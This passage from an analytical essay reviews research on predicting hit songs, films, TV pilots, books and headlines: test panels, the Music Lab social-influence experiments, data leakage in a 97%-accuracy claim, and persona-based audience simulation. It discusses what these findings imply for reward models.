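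Selection also complicates the best-known academic study of how networks choose. For *All Hits Are Flukes*, the sociologists Bielby and Bielby (1994) followed the 112 pilots that four American networks commissioned for the 1991–92 season. The networks scheduled 38 of them. A pilot that its network had described as coming from the producer of an earlier hit had a 55% chance of selection, against 33% for others. Yet among the shows that aired, the producer's record had no significant relationship with ratings or with whether the show returned for a second year. Bielby and Bielby conclude that all hits do seem to be flukes. (They credit the phrase to Jeff Sagansky of CBS. Revenge of the Masked Scheduler credits it to Brandon Tartikoff of NBC.)

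That conclusion goes further than the data support. With at most 38 shows, a correlation would have to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. And if networks favored established producers, a newcomer's pilot had to be better than theirs to be chosen, so the newcomers' shows that aired would do about as well as the others even if a good track record was an advantage across all 112 pilots. Bielby and Bielby also had no test scores, so their result is not direct evidence about testing. It does suggest that executives put a lot of weight on a signal that did little to predict which of their chosen shows would succeed.

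A fair trial would require a network to write down its forecasts, air a random selection of pilots regardless of their scores, and treat them all alike. No network would pay to do that with expensive dramas. Amazon came somewhat closer from 2013, when it began putting batches of pilots online and inviting customers to rate them, so the public could watch even the ones it rejected. But Amazon still chose which pilots became series, and people who rate a free episode highly may not watch ten more. Developers of reward models could run a fair trial more easily, because publishing a joke costs almost nothing. They could release a random sample of low-scoring jokes along with the high-scoring ones and count the responses to both.

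Such a trial could also show how much a developer would gain by imitating a test panel more closely. If the panel's scores correlate at 0.6 with audiences' responses, a model that reproduced those scores perfectly would also reach only 0.6.

### What a panel is good at noticing

Paura told the Los Angeles Times that market research was never meant to forecast the future, and that National Research Group had drifted into forecasting because its clients wanted it. Its box-office forecasts came mainly from tracking surveys, which measure whether people have heard of a film and intend to see it. Paura had an interest in saying this, because the firm had some embarrassing misses. But the claim fits how studios and networks use test screenings and pilot tests, which is mostly to find out what is wrong and whether they can fix it.

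Test panels should be better at identifying confusion than at predicting success. A viewer who says "I didn't understand the ending" is reporting something that just happened to them, while one who says "I would watch this every week" is guessing about their own behavior months later, when they will have other things to watch and will know what their friends think. *Seinfeld*'s test viewers couldn't tell whether Jerry worked as a comedian or whether his stand-up routines took place outside the story. They predicted the show's success poorly, but confusion among that many viewers does show that the pilot was confusing. American viewers likewise thought that *License Revoked*, the original title of a James Bond film, had to do with driving, and the studio changed it to *Licence to Kill*.

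Comedies gain the most from test screenings, according to Hoyt's assistant editor, who says that filmmakers will add a risky joke and see how people react. The filmmakers can hear immediately whether the audience laughs, and they can use that reaction to choose between two lines. This is easier than predicting how the whole film will do, because both lines would reach the same audience in the same scene with the same advertising, so nearly everything that makes a hit hard to forecast is equal for both.

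Panels can also identify characters whom people want to see more of. Brooks writes that early tests of the sitcom *Family Ties* picked out Michael J. Fox, though its producer preferred to credit his own observation of the studio audience. NBC recut the *Scrubs* pilot to give more time to supporting characters who had done well. When test viewers of *Justified* objected to the death of Boyd Crowder, the makers let him live, and he became an important part of the series. Tests can also correct assumptions about who will like a show. ABC expected *Desperate Housewives* to appeal mainly to women, but the test showed that men liked it just as much, and the same was true of the eventual audience.

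Inferring a cause from a falling line is much less safe. In 1966 CBS dropped the actress Chris Noel from the comedy *Pistols and Petticoats* because the graph plunged whenever she appeared. *Time* calls the plunge inexplicable. Viewers might have disliked her acting, her character, her lines or the subplot she was in, and the buttons couldn't show which. Brooks recommends following up dials by asking viewers why they felt as they did at each point, and doesn't regard dials as a substitute for a full test.

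The studio could get a clearer answer from an experiment that randomly assigns half of the recruits to watch one version and half to watch another. With 200 people in each half, if 70 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other said they would "definitely recommend" the film, the difference would be just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. The result would show which version this kind of audience prefers, which is often all filmmakers need to know, though it wouldn't show how much money either version will make. A reward model can make the same kind of comparison between drafts of one scene for less money, provided someone has checked its preferences against those of real viewers.

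A scene that tests poorly isn't always one to cut. Test audiences for *The Wizard of Oz* felt that "Over the Rainbow" slowed down the action, and the film's makers had to fight to keep it. The song won an Academy Award and became the one people most associate with Judy Garland. The test audience may have been right about the pace, and a dial would have recorded a dip during the song, but not whether people were still humming it a week later.

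## How well models predict hits

A test screening requires a nearly finished film and several hundred people. Studios, record companies and publishers would save a lot of money if a model could forecast success from a script, a recording or a manuscript. Researchers and companies have claimed for over twenty years that models can do this, and some report accuracy as high as 97%. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how rare hits were in the test and what information the model was given about each work.

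### Rare hits and high accuracy

Suppose 1 song in 100 becomes a hit, and a model is right about 90% of hits and 90% of misses. Out of 10,000 new songs, 100 are hits, and the model flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 misses, or 990 songs. The share of flagged songs that turn out to be hits is

90 / (90 + 990) = 0.083,

or about 8%. For half of the flagged songs to be hits, the model would have to be right about 99.1% of the misses. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a model that called every song a miss would be 99% accurate.

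The 90% model could still be useful. A record company that listened only to the 1,080 flagged songs would hear 90 of the 100 hits with about a ninth of the work. But it couldn't afford to promote every flagged song.

Researchers often test models on collections in which hits are much more common than in real life. In *SpotHitPy*, Dimolitsas, Kantarelis and Fouka (2023) assembled nearly 18,500 hits and non-hits and predicted Billboard success from Spotify's audio measurements with about 86% accuracy. If their model correctly classified 86% of hits and 86% of non-hits, and 1 song in 100 were a hit, only about 6% of the songs it labeled as hits would actually be hits.

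A model's measured accuracy also depends on which songs count as non-hits. University of Bristol's *Can science predict a hit song?* describes a project that compared songs that reached the UK top five with songs that peaked between 30th and 40th. Even the lower group had done better than most releases, so the project tested whether big successes could be told from small ones, which is a different problem from the one a company faces when choosing among unreleased demos.

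### Songs judged from the recording

The company Polyphonic HMI marketed software called "Hit Song Science", which was supposed to determine whether a song was likely to be a hit, according to Creative Commons' *Building the perfect hit song*. The idea had some academic support from Dhanaraj and Logan's *Automatic Prediction of Hit Songs*, which used the sound and lyrics of 1,700 songs to separate hits from non-hits and reported results "much better than random". Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science*, then tested the idea on 32,978 songs. Trained listeners at a music data company had labeled each song in detail, including its mood, language and instruments. Three of the labels recorded whether the song's popularity had been low, medium or high, based on sources such as hit charts.

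Pachet and Roy trained classifiers on one part of the collection and tested them on the rest. They scored each classifier with the F-measure, which combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. They calculated it separately for songs with a label and songs without it, and reported the lower figure, so a classifier couldn't do well by always answering "no". The table gives the results in percent.

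| Popularity | Standard audio features | Sony's audio features | Human labels | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 35 | 41 | 27 |
| Medium | 36 | 34 | 37 | 22 |
| High | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Pachet and Roy concluded that the classifiers had learned practically nothing about popularity. This seems too strong for the first two rows, where every classifier beat random guessing by at least eight points, although a set of features they call "dumb" accounted for a good part of the gain. The conclusion does hold for highly popular songs. Even hundreds of human labels didn't help there, so poor audio analysis can't be the whole explanation.

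The same audio methods did learn some subjective qualities. For the label "nostalgic", classifiers using Sony's features scored 48%, compared with 6% for random guessing. The classifiers could therefore partly reproduce a trained listener's judgment of a song's mood, which is similar to what a reward model does, but they couldn't tell which songs had become hits. A shortage of examples may partly explain this failure, because highly popular songs were rare and Pachet and Roy found that classifiers did better with more training examples.

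Carleton University data scientist Hoda Khalil and colleagues later analyzed more than 600,000 songs and found no significant correlations between acoustic features and popularity, according to Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*. With that many songs, even a correlation of 0.003 would be statistically significant, so Khalil presumably means that no correlation was large enough to matter.

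All these studies reduced a song to measurements such as tempo or loudness. *Predicting Audio Popularity* (2026) notes that most research relies on platforms or datasets that don't provide the audio. The negative results are therefore weak evidence of what a current model could learn from whole recordings.

### Brain scans of listeners

Another approach is to forecast a song's sales from how a few people respond to it. Berns and Moore (2011), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, used brain scans of adolescents listening to 15-second clips of songs. The 120 songs were by unsigned or little-known musicians, so the listeners were unlikely to recognize them. About three years later, Berns and Moore found sales figures for 87 of the songs and compared them with the scans of 27 listeners.

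Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, correlated at 0.32 with the logarithm of sales. The listeners' ratings of how much they liked the songs correlated at only 0.11, which was not significant. This is some evidence that brain responses can contain information that is missing from ratings. However, with 87 songs, the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance. The sales figures also included whole albums, which people may have bought for other songs.

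When Berns and Moore defined a hit as 15,000 copies sold, their model correctly classified 80% of the non-hits but only 30% of the hits. It wrongly flagged the other 20% of non-hits as hits, so being flagged raised a song's odds of being a hit by a factor of 1.5 (30% / 20%), compared with 9 for the 90% model above.

Berns and Moore's experiment was originally about social influence, and they went back to the data after hearing some of the songs on the radio, according to *A Sound Prediction* (Leeuwis, Pistone and colleagues, 2021). Leeuwis and colleagues ran their own experiment using scalp electrodes, which are cheaper than a scanner. Thirty people heard fragments of 24 songs from two new albums, one by Kehlani and one by Charli XCX. The more similar the listeners' brain activity was during a song, the more Spotify streams it tended to have three weeks and ten months later.

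That forecast worked best when combined with data on which songs had been released as singles. Record companies choose and promote singles, so this part of the forecast comes from the company's decision. Because the experiment covered only two artists, it can't show whether the method would find a hit by an unknown singer.

In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) suggest that brain activity may forecast strangers' choices because people share their first emotional reactions more widely than their final decisions, which also depend on personal considerations. They used scans of about 40 people in each of two experiments, one on crowdfunding projects and one on videos. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the choices of large online groups, whether or not these groups were demographically similar to the people scanned. The scanned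 people's own choices forecast those of the online groups only in the crowdfunding experiment, and only for the most similar group.

If this holds for songs and jokes, early reactions might transfer to new audiences better than ratings do. But the researchers recruited the online groups for the study, and the groups' preferences correlated only weakly with outcomes in the real crowdfunding (0.12) and video (0.24) markets. A model could therefore predict such a group's choices well and still predict market success poorly.

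### The 97% result

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported much higher accuracy with much simpler equipment. Thirty-three people wore heart sensors while listening to 24 songs chosen by a streaming service. The service counted 13 as hits, with over 700,000 streams each, and the other 11 as flops. Commercial software converted the heart data into a measure called "immersion", which is meant to combine attention and emotion. Zak co-founded the company that sells this software, and Scientific American reports that the paper doesn't explain how the conversion works.

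Among songs listeners didn't already know, average liking was almost identical for hits and flops (4.49 and 4.48 out of 10). Average immersion was slightly higher for hits. A simple statistical model using immersion and one related measure correctly classified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops. That is about 16 of the 24 songs, compared with 13 if every song had been labeled a hit.

Merritt and colleagues considered 24 songs too few for machine learning, so they used software to generate 10,000 artificial data points that resembled the real ones. They trained a more flexible model on half of these and tested it on the other half, where it was right 97% of the time.

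Researchers at Princeton University found that this accuracy came from data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. The mistake was to create the extra data, a step called oversampling, before separating the training data from the test data. In a simplified example of how this produces a high score, song A is a hit with an immersion of 4.20, song B is a flop with 4.18, and the artificial data points are slightly altered copies of the real songs.

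1. The software makes about 400 copies of each song. Those of A have values such as 4.199 and 4.201 and the label "hit". Those of B have values such as 4.179 and 4.181 and the label "flop".
2. The researchers shuffle all the copies and divide them in half, so each half contains about 200 copies of A and 200 of B.
3. The model gets a test copy with a value of 4.201. It looks for the three most similar copies in the training half, finds three copies of A, and answers "hit".
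4. The researchers count this as a correct prediction about new data, but the model has only recognized song A.

The method would work just as well if someone had labeled the songs at random. The training half would contain no copies of a new song, so the model would have to rely on any general link between immersion and hits.

Merritt and colleagues' combined model gave almost all the weight to a model that answers according to the most similar training examples. Their software drew new values from patterns in the data instead of simply copying it, but the Princeton researchers found they could still reach 100% accuracy on the artificial data. They think the original songs can probably be reconstructed from either half of that data. After the Princeton researchers corrected the error, accuracy on the original data was "little better than random".

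Merritt and colleagues also tested their model on the 24 real songs, and it got 23 right. This wasn't an independent test either, because the artificial data came from those same songs. They acknowledge that they had no outside songs to test on and that the model might have overfitted, that is, learned the peculiarities of its training data. The right procedure is to set some songs aside, generate artificial data only from the others, and test on the songs set aside. With 24 songs, even that result would be very uncertain.

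Medical researchers have made the same mistake. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated it on 10,000 random data points with random labels, which no model can predict. Their model reached an AUC of 0.95 when they oversampled before splitting the data, but only 0.48 when they split first. Guessing gives 0.5. They then repeated the methods of eleven studies on predicting premature birth, most of which had reported nearly perfect results. When they split the data before oversampling, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.62.

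### Scripts and novels

In *From Story Line to Box Office* (2007), Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang tried to predict a film's return on investment from its story. They fitted a model to the plots of 200 films, using readers' answers to questions about each story and measures of the language, and tested it on 81 others. Choosing films by the model's forecasts would have earned a better return than choosing at random.

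The texts were detailed plot summaries from a website for people who don't mind spoilers, not scripts. Someone who has seen the finished film may describe a scene more vividly because the actors performed it well, and a studio reading a script wouldn't have that information. Studios had already approved all these films, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would do on scripts they rejected.

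*The Bestseller Code* (2016), by Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers, describes a model that tells New York Times bestsellers from other novels about 80% of the time, using only features of the text such as topics and style. Suppose 1 in 200 published novels becomes a bestseller, and the model correctly classifies 80% of bestsellers and 80% of other novels. Out of 1,000 novels, it would flag 4 of the 5 bestsellers and 199 of the others as bestsellers, so about 2% of the flagged novels would be bestsellers.

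An author's fame can also affect the results of a test that uses only text. Some novelists have one bestseller after another, partly because readers look for their names. If a model trains on some of an author's books and is tested on others, it can predict hits by recognizing the author's style. A fairer test would keep all of an author's books in either the training set or the test set, or use only first novels.

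### Critics whose praise is a bad sign

An expert's early judgment can also be a sign of the opposite result. UC Davis' *Can Movie Reviews Predict Box Office Success?* describes a study led by Pantelis Loupos of Rotten Tomatoes reviews that critics published before a film's release. Some critics were "harbingers of failure", meaning that films they praised tended to have weak opening weekends and films they disliked tended to do well. *Baywatch* and *Tomb Raider*, for example, got positive early reviews and had dismal openings. Loupos writes in UC Davis' *Because You Love the Movie, I Know It Will Fail* that the pattern also appeared among the site's "top critics".

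Loupos stresses that critics differ, and the result doesn't mean that good reviews generally hurt a film. It does mean that a reward model trained on these unrepresentative critics' verdicts could predict their future reviews very accurately and still rank films in nearly the opposite order from the box office. A studio that knew who the harbingers were could reverse their verdicts to get a useful forecast. But among hundreds of critics, a few will look like harbingers by luck, so a studio should first check that the pattern continues with later films.

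The critics may still be right about the films. A critic who prefers small dramas will often praise films that open in few cinemas, and those films will earn little on their opening weekend even if everyone who sees them is delighted. Opening weekends also depend heavily on advertising, since few people have friends who have already seen the film and told them about it.

### Forecasts that use fame, budgets or early sales

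Forecasts usually improve when a model has information beyond the work itself. Sharda and Delen (2006) used information such as star value and the number of screens to predict which of nine box-office revenue bands a film would fall into. Their model was right about 37% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Merritt and colleagues cite this study but write that predictions of hit films have been no better than a coin flip, even with information about stars, directors and budgets, which understates at least this result.

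Distributors book more cinemas for films they expect to do well, so if a model uses the number of screens, its predictions are partly based on the industry's own forecast. Such predictions can be useful to a cinema planning its staffing, but not to a studio choosing between two scripts.

Early sales are even more informative. Cabansag and Ntegeka (2025), in *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features*, reached about 97% accuracy on Spotify's daily US Top 200 charts for 2024, the same figure as in the heart-sensor study. Their model could use stream counts and earlier chart positions, which reflect how much people were already listening. They report that audio features alone had some predictive power, but the 97% figure is for the full model.

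Such a forecast could help a record company decide which of its current releases to advertise, but it is very weak evidence that a model can detect from the audio what makes a song popular. Early streams can also help cause later ones, because listeners notice what others are playing.

### Language models as simulated audiences

A developer can ask a language model how people would react to a work instead of measuring the work's features. Some developers simulate an audience by giving the model a series of personas, such as a retired teacher or a young city dweller, and averaging the answers.

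Headlines are a good test because the news site Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks, so neither the article's subject nor its author's fame can explain the difference. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a prompt that described a generic reader, and gave each the same number of attempts. In 188 headline tests with clear winners, the personas picked the winner 39% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 42% with GPT-4.1. The generic prompt picked it 55% and 62% of the time.

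The personas did better than the generic reader in an additional comparison on Reddit posts, though Maiorano collected those data less consistently. The single set of ten personas may also have been a bad panel.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, based their personas on real people. They took three collections of rated images and wrote a short profile of each rater, with details such as age and education. A small model that can read images then rated the pictures as each person. After they adjusted the model's scores to the human scale, a prompt without personas predicted the average ratings of photographs slightly better than the personas did. The personas did slightly better on paintings, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

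The profiles contained little information about individual taste. For new raters, a statistical model that used the whole profile was worse at predicting how their scores differed from the average than one that ignored it. A rater's scores for other images explained 18% to 31% of these differences, though part of that reflects how generously the person scores in general. The comments written by the model that simulated the viewers did reflect their personas, even in a collection where it predicted differences between groups that were the opposite of the real ones. A simulated viewer can therefore sound convincing without rating pictures as the real person would.

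Training models on what audiences do works much better than asking, at least for headlines. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained models on Upworthy's headline tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on 2,892 headline pairs from later tests.

| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small language model (Qwen3 8B), asked | 53.7% |
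| Word-based classifier, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Tiny language model (Qwen3 0.6B), trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Better prompting didn't close the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 71.2% right even when Jung and An showed it the ten most similar solved pairs each time. The small model that they only prompted favored headlines with question marks, which got fewer clicks. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that question marks would reduce clicks but underestimated by how much.

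This is good evidence that a model can predict a real audience's behavior from text alone, and the test headlines were newer than the training headlines. But Jung and An chose pairs with clear differences in clicks, which makes the task easier. When their models had to pick the best of all an article's headlines, usually about four, they succeeded slightly less than half the time. The results also come from one particular audience, Upworthy's readers from 2013 to 2015, and clicking a headline is a much smaller commitment than buying a novel.

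Training helped more for some behaviors than for others. On 200 new short videos, a trained model given the videos' titles and images predicted which of two got more likes per view 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Claude Sonnet. Text-only models did little better than chance at predicting how long people watched a video. Knowing what a reader had clicked before improved predictions of news clicks more than training did. With that history, the trained model and Sonnet both picked the right article about 38% of the time in the larger follow-up test, where guessing gives roughly 22%. A company that wants to please a particular person may gain more from that person's past choices than from a better model of what people like in general.

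Companies that sell audience forecasts sometimes report higher figures. MarketCast's *Trailer to Ticket* (2025) describes a system that predicts responses to film trailers. MarketCast trained it on past tests and new surveys of real people, and reports "90%+ accuracy" on 30 trailers. The system predicted whether people would say they intended to see the film, not whether they bought tickets.

MarketCast doesn't say how it calculated accuracy. If it subtracted the average error from 100%, a high score could be easy to get. Suppose that for every trailer, between 40% and 60% of viewers said they would see the film. Someone who guessed 50% each time would never be off by more than ten points, and so would be at least "90% accurate". A studio considering the service could ask for forecasts before its next twenty films open, then check whether they predict ticket sales better than a simple forecast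 from each film's budget and number of screens.

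## How much of a hit is made by other people's choices

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. Its later success could mean that they misjudged a book that was bound to succeed, or that the book got lucky. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) point out that we could find out which by rerunning history many times from the day of publication and counting how often the book became a hit. We can't rerun history, but Salganik and colleagues did something close to it with songs in an experiment known as the Music Lab.

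### Eight copies of one market

The Music Lab was a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. To check that the songs were unfamiliar, Salganik and colleagues showed the list to a college radio DJ and a music editor, who recognized none of them. (They also asked visitors about a band they had made up, Peter on Fire, and 14% said they had heard of it.)

The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, took part in one of two experiments. They listened to as many songs as they liked, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads, so each was a separate run of the same market.

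Experiment 1 showed the songs in a grid in random order. Experiment 2 listed them from most to least downloaded in the eight worlds, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the current leader | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality among people choosing alone | 0.24 | 0.19 |
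| Inequality in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The inequality figures are Gini coefficients, which are 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. Hits were bigger in every world than among people choosing alone, and bigger still when the list put the most downloaded songs at the top.

### Measuring unpredictability

To measure how much the worlds differed, Salganik and colleagues used each song's market share, its percentage of all downloads in a world. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share between two worlds. Suppose a song gets 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third. The differences are 3, 9 and 6 points, so its unpredictability is

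(3 + 9 + 6) / 3 = 6 points.

Eight worlds make 28 pairs to compare, and the overall figure is the average over all 48 songs. Some difference would arise even without social influence, because no two groups of 700 people are identical. The researchers therefore randomly split the people who had chosen alone into two halves, compared the halves in the same way, and repeated this 1,000 times.

In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other significantly more than the random halves did. Salganik and Watts report that unpredictability was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

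Luck had limits, since the songs that people liked best when choosing alone never did very badly and the ones they liked least never did extremely well. The best-liked songs also varied most in market share, so failure was easier to predict than success. Television researchers say the same about pilots.

### How much a perfect panel could forecast

The people who chose alone resemble a panel of raters. Salganik and Watts tested how well their preferences forecast the worlds in experiment 2. They used each song's share among people choosing alone as the forecast, and added up the errors over all 48 songs. The total error was 0.65. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every song an equal share would have had an error of 0.77, so knowing the panel's exact preferences reduced the error by only

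(0.77 − 0.65) / 0.77 = 16%.

The measure exaggerates how bad this result is for reward models, for two reasons. First, each world had only about 1,000 downloads. If downloads were independent, sampling error alone would produce a total error of roughly 0.2, but it would be negligible in a market with millions of customers. Second, the forecast assumed that hits would be no bigger in the worlds than among people choosing alone. They were much bigger, so even if the forecast had ranked all 48 songs correctly, it would have greatly underestimated the winners' shares. A record company could correct for this by assuming that leading songs will pull further ahead.

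Salganik and Watts also ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Here the panel's preferences reduced the error by 38%. These participants listened to about twice as many songs, and the researchers suspect this kept good songs from going unnoticed.

A song's success in one population barely helped predict its success in the other. Using a world from experiment 3 to forecast one from experiment 2 reduced the error by 2%, and the reverse increased it by 3%. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of experiment 3. Even the preferences of the other population's panel were more informative than that population's hits. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons "purely suggestive", but they give some reason to worry that a model trained on one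 country's charts may predict poorly in another.

### Whether good songs recover

In a further experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let some worlds develop normally for a while and then inverted the download counts. They swapped the count and list position of the most popular song with those of the least popular, did the same for the second most and second least popular, and so on.

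The false counts swayed listeners at first, and some songs later became popular because of them. But the best songs recovered in the long run, according to a summary in Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*. With the false counts, people also downloaded fewer songs overall, and popularity matched appeal less closely.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such recovery is normal. In the two inverted worlds, the former leader started at the bottom of the list. Among the second half of participants after the switch, it got 75 downloads in one world, compared with 74 for the song that had been last, and 99 compared with 58 in the other.

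Van de Rijt's explanation is that most people follow the crowd only part of the way. Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but by luck 95% of the early listeners chose A. If the next listeners go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose A. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so A's lead shrinks and later listeners feel less pressure to choose it. A keeps its lead only if new listeners choose it at least as often as earlier listeners did.

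We can write this as

chance of choosing A = w × (A's share so far) + (1 − w) × (share who would choose A alone),

where w is the weight people give to the crowd. In Pólya's urn, the model in which two equally good songs can end up with any split of the downloads, w is 1 and the market never corrects itself. With any smaller w, A's share eventually falls back to 15%. But "eventually" can be a very long time. At w = 0.5, halving A's undeserved lead takes four times as many listeners as there have been so far. At w = 0.9, it takes about a thousand times as many, by which time most songs would have left the charts.

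To measure how far the correction went in the Music Lab, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The songs' ranking in each half was then compared with their ranking among people who chose alone. The table shows the average rank correlation across the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation for a similar number of downloads by people who chose alone.

| | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark for later half |
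|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. By the later half of experiment 1, people were choosing songs in almost the order their appeal would predict. The remaining gap in experiment 2 may be smaller than it looks, because the benchmark downloads were part of the ranking they were compared with. These figures make a panel's preferences look much more useful than the 16% does. The results differ because van de Rijt asks whether better songs rank higher, while Salganik and Watts ask how large each song's share will be. A company deciding how much to spend on a song needs to know both.

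Early luck still mattered in experiment 2. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted its later market shares better than the preferences of everyone who had chosen alone. In experiment 1, the preferences of those who had chosen alone predicted market shares better.

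Van de Rijt then ran a longer test with 5,068 people and seven two-option questions, including which wallpaper, artwork or piece of music they preferred. The option that fewer people picked when choosing alone was falsely shown as starting with more than 100 votes, and the other with fewer than 10. Roughly half of the first 100 people chose the option with the false lead, but the better-liked option ended up ahead on all seven questions.

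The result changed in another version, where each person was offered only what two earlier participants had chosen. If those two had made the same choice, the software automatically recorded it again. The less-liked option then kept its lead on two of the seven questions, though not on those about wallpaper, art or music. Van de Rijt concludes that a bad option usually stays on top because people rarely come across the alternatives. This is true of much of the entertainment business, where listeners can't choose a song that no radio station or playlist plays.

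### Trying a song and liking it

Epstein and colleagues describe an analysis of the Music Lab by Krumme and others, which found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not how much they liked what they heard. Once someone had listened to a song, its popularity did not affect whether they downloaded it.

This would explain why a later laboratory experiment by Antenore and colleagues found no social influence. It used only ten songs, so participants had time to hear them all and didn't need other people's choices as a guide. Position on the page also matters, and in one experiment cited by Epstein and colleagues it had twice the effect of social influence. Part of the added unpredictability in experiment 2 therefore probably came from putting the leading songs at the top.

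Epstein and colleagues' own experiment used AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals instead of songs. More than 10,000 people used the site, where they could vote for an animal by "feeding" it. As with the songs, showing people the earlier votes made the results unpredictable and produced a few big winners. But people can judge a picture at a glance, so the experiment couldn't distinguish choosing to try something from liking it.

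If popularity mostly affects what people try, liking is much easier for a reward model to predict than sales. In experiment 1 of the Music Lab, a song's average star rating correlated at 0.87 with the chance that someone who heard it would download it, but the number of people who would listen was unpredictable.

Language models appear to be influenced more than people are by other listeners' choices. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with 13 language models, using the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each simulated listener chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. On average, the markets produced by models that answer without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as the human ones. Those produced by reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than the human ones, and when songs were sorted by popularity, the markets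 from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less so. The comparison is rough because people heard recordings while the models read lyrics. Still, a developer who used one of the more easily influenced models to simulate an audience could greatly overestimate the role of luck.

### Ignorance and chance

A forecast may be bad because the forecaster doesn't know enough or because the outcome is partly random. More data can fix only the first problem. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to separate the two by predicting how many times people would share a link on Twitter, using only information available before it was posted. Using 852 million posts from February 2015, they trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

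They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Information about the content, such as its topic and how widely people had shared the same link before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the poster, such as their follower count, gave almost 0.2. The poster's past success alone did nearly as well as all the other information combined, and adding it raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset of posts with complete information.

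Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is probably chance, because adding more information hardly helped. I don't think that follows, because their content measures covered the website, subject category and topic, but not whether a piece was funny, moving or well written. A model given the whole text might detect something those measures missed, as the click-trained headline models did on Upworthy.

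Martin and colleagues' simulations are better evidence for a limit, because there the forecaster could know everything. The simulations used an artificial network of 7 million accounts, in which each link had a fixed chance of spreading from one account to the next. When every link was equally contagious, a forecaster who knew that chance and the starting account could reach an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied between links by about 15% of the average, the limit fell to 0.60. This is probably because the most contagious links sometimes spread enormously and sometimes don't, and these few cases account for most of the variation.

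Small errors in judging quality also made forecasts much less accurate. In a version where the limit was otherwise high, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%. A reward model's estimate of how funny a joke is surely has errors at least that large. The exact limits depend on a very simplified network, but the results show that a forecaster can know a work's quality perfectly and still be wrong about how far it will spread.

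### Which claims about reward models this limits

One objection to the Music Lab is that its songs were obscure and perhaps similar in quality. Salganik and colleagues expected results to be less predictable when songs were closer in quality, so a market with a few excellent songs and many terrible ones should be easier to forecast. But they also expected luck to matter more when listeners had more songs to choose from, and real listeners have far more than the 48 in the experiment.

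Salganik and colleagues think social influence is much stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets also have advertising, critics and media coverage. This stronger influence could make success harder to forecast from the song alone, but easier to forecast for a company that controls the advertising and knows which song it will promote.

The limit therefore applies to using a score to forecast sales, streams or upvotes from the work alone. A reward model could still predict which of two jokes people will prefer if they read both without seeing any votes. A score could also improve a company's odds across many releases, since better-liked songs did better on average.

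Reward models can learn from public votes even though luck affects which story wins. Suppose one story would get more upvotes than another in 70% of reruns of the same forum. The training data record only one run, so 30% of such labels will favor the story that usually loses. A model can still learn which kinds of story tend to win, because luck is unrelated to the text and averages out over thousands of pairs. But the model's expected accuracy on those pairs could not exceed 70%, and some of its errors would be cases where the better-liked story was unlucky. Having a few hundred readers judge the stories without seeing the vote counts would show how often that happens.

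## What happens when a model is trained to please the score

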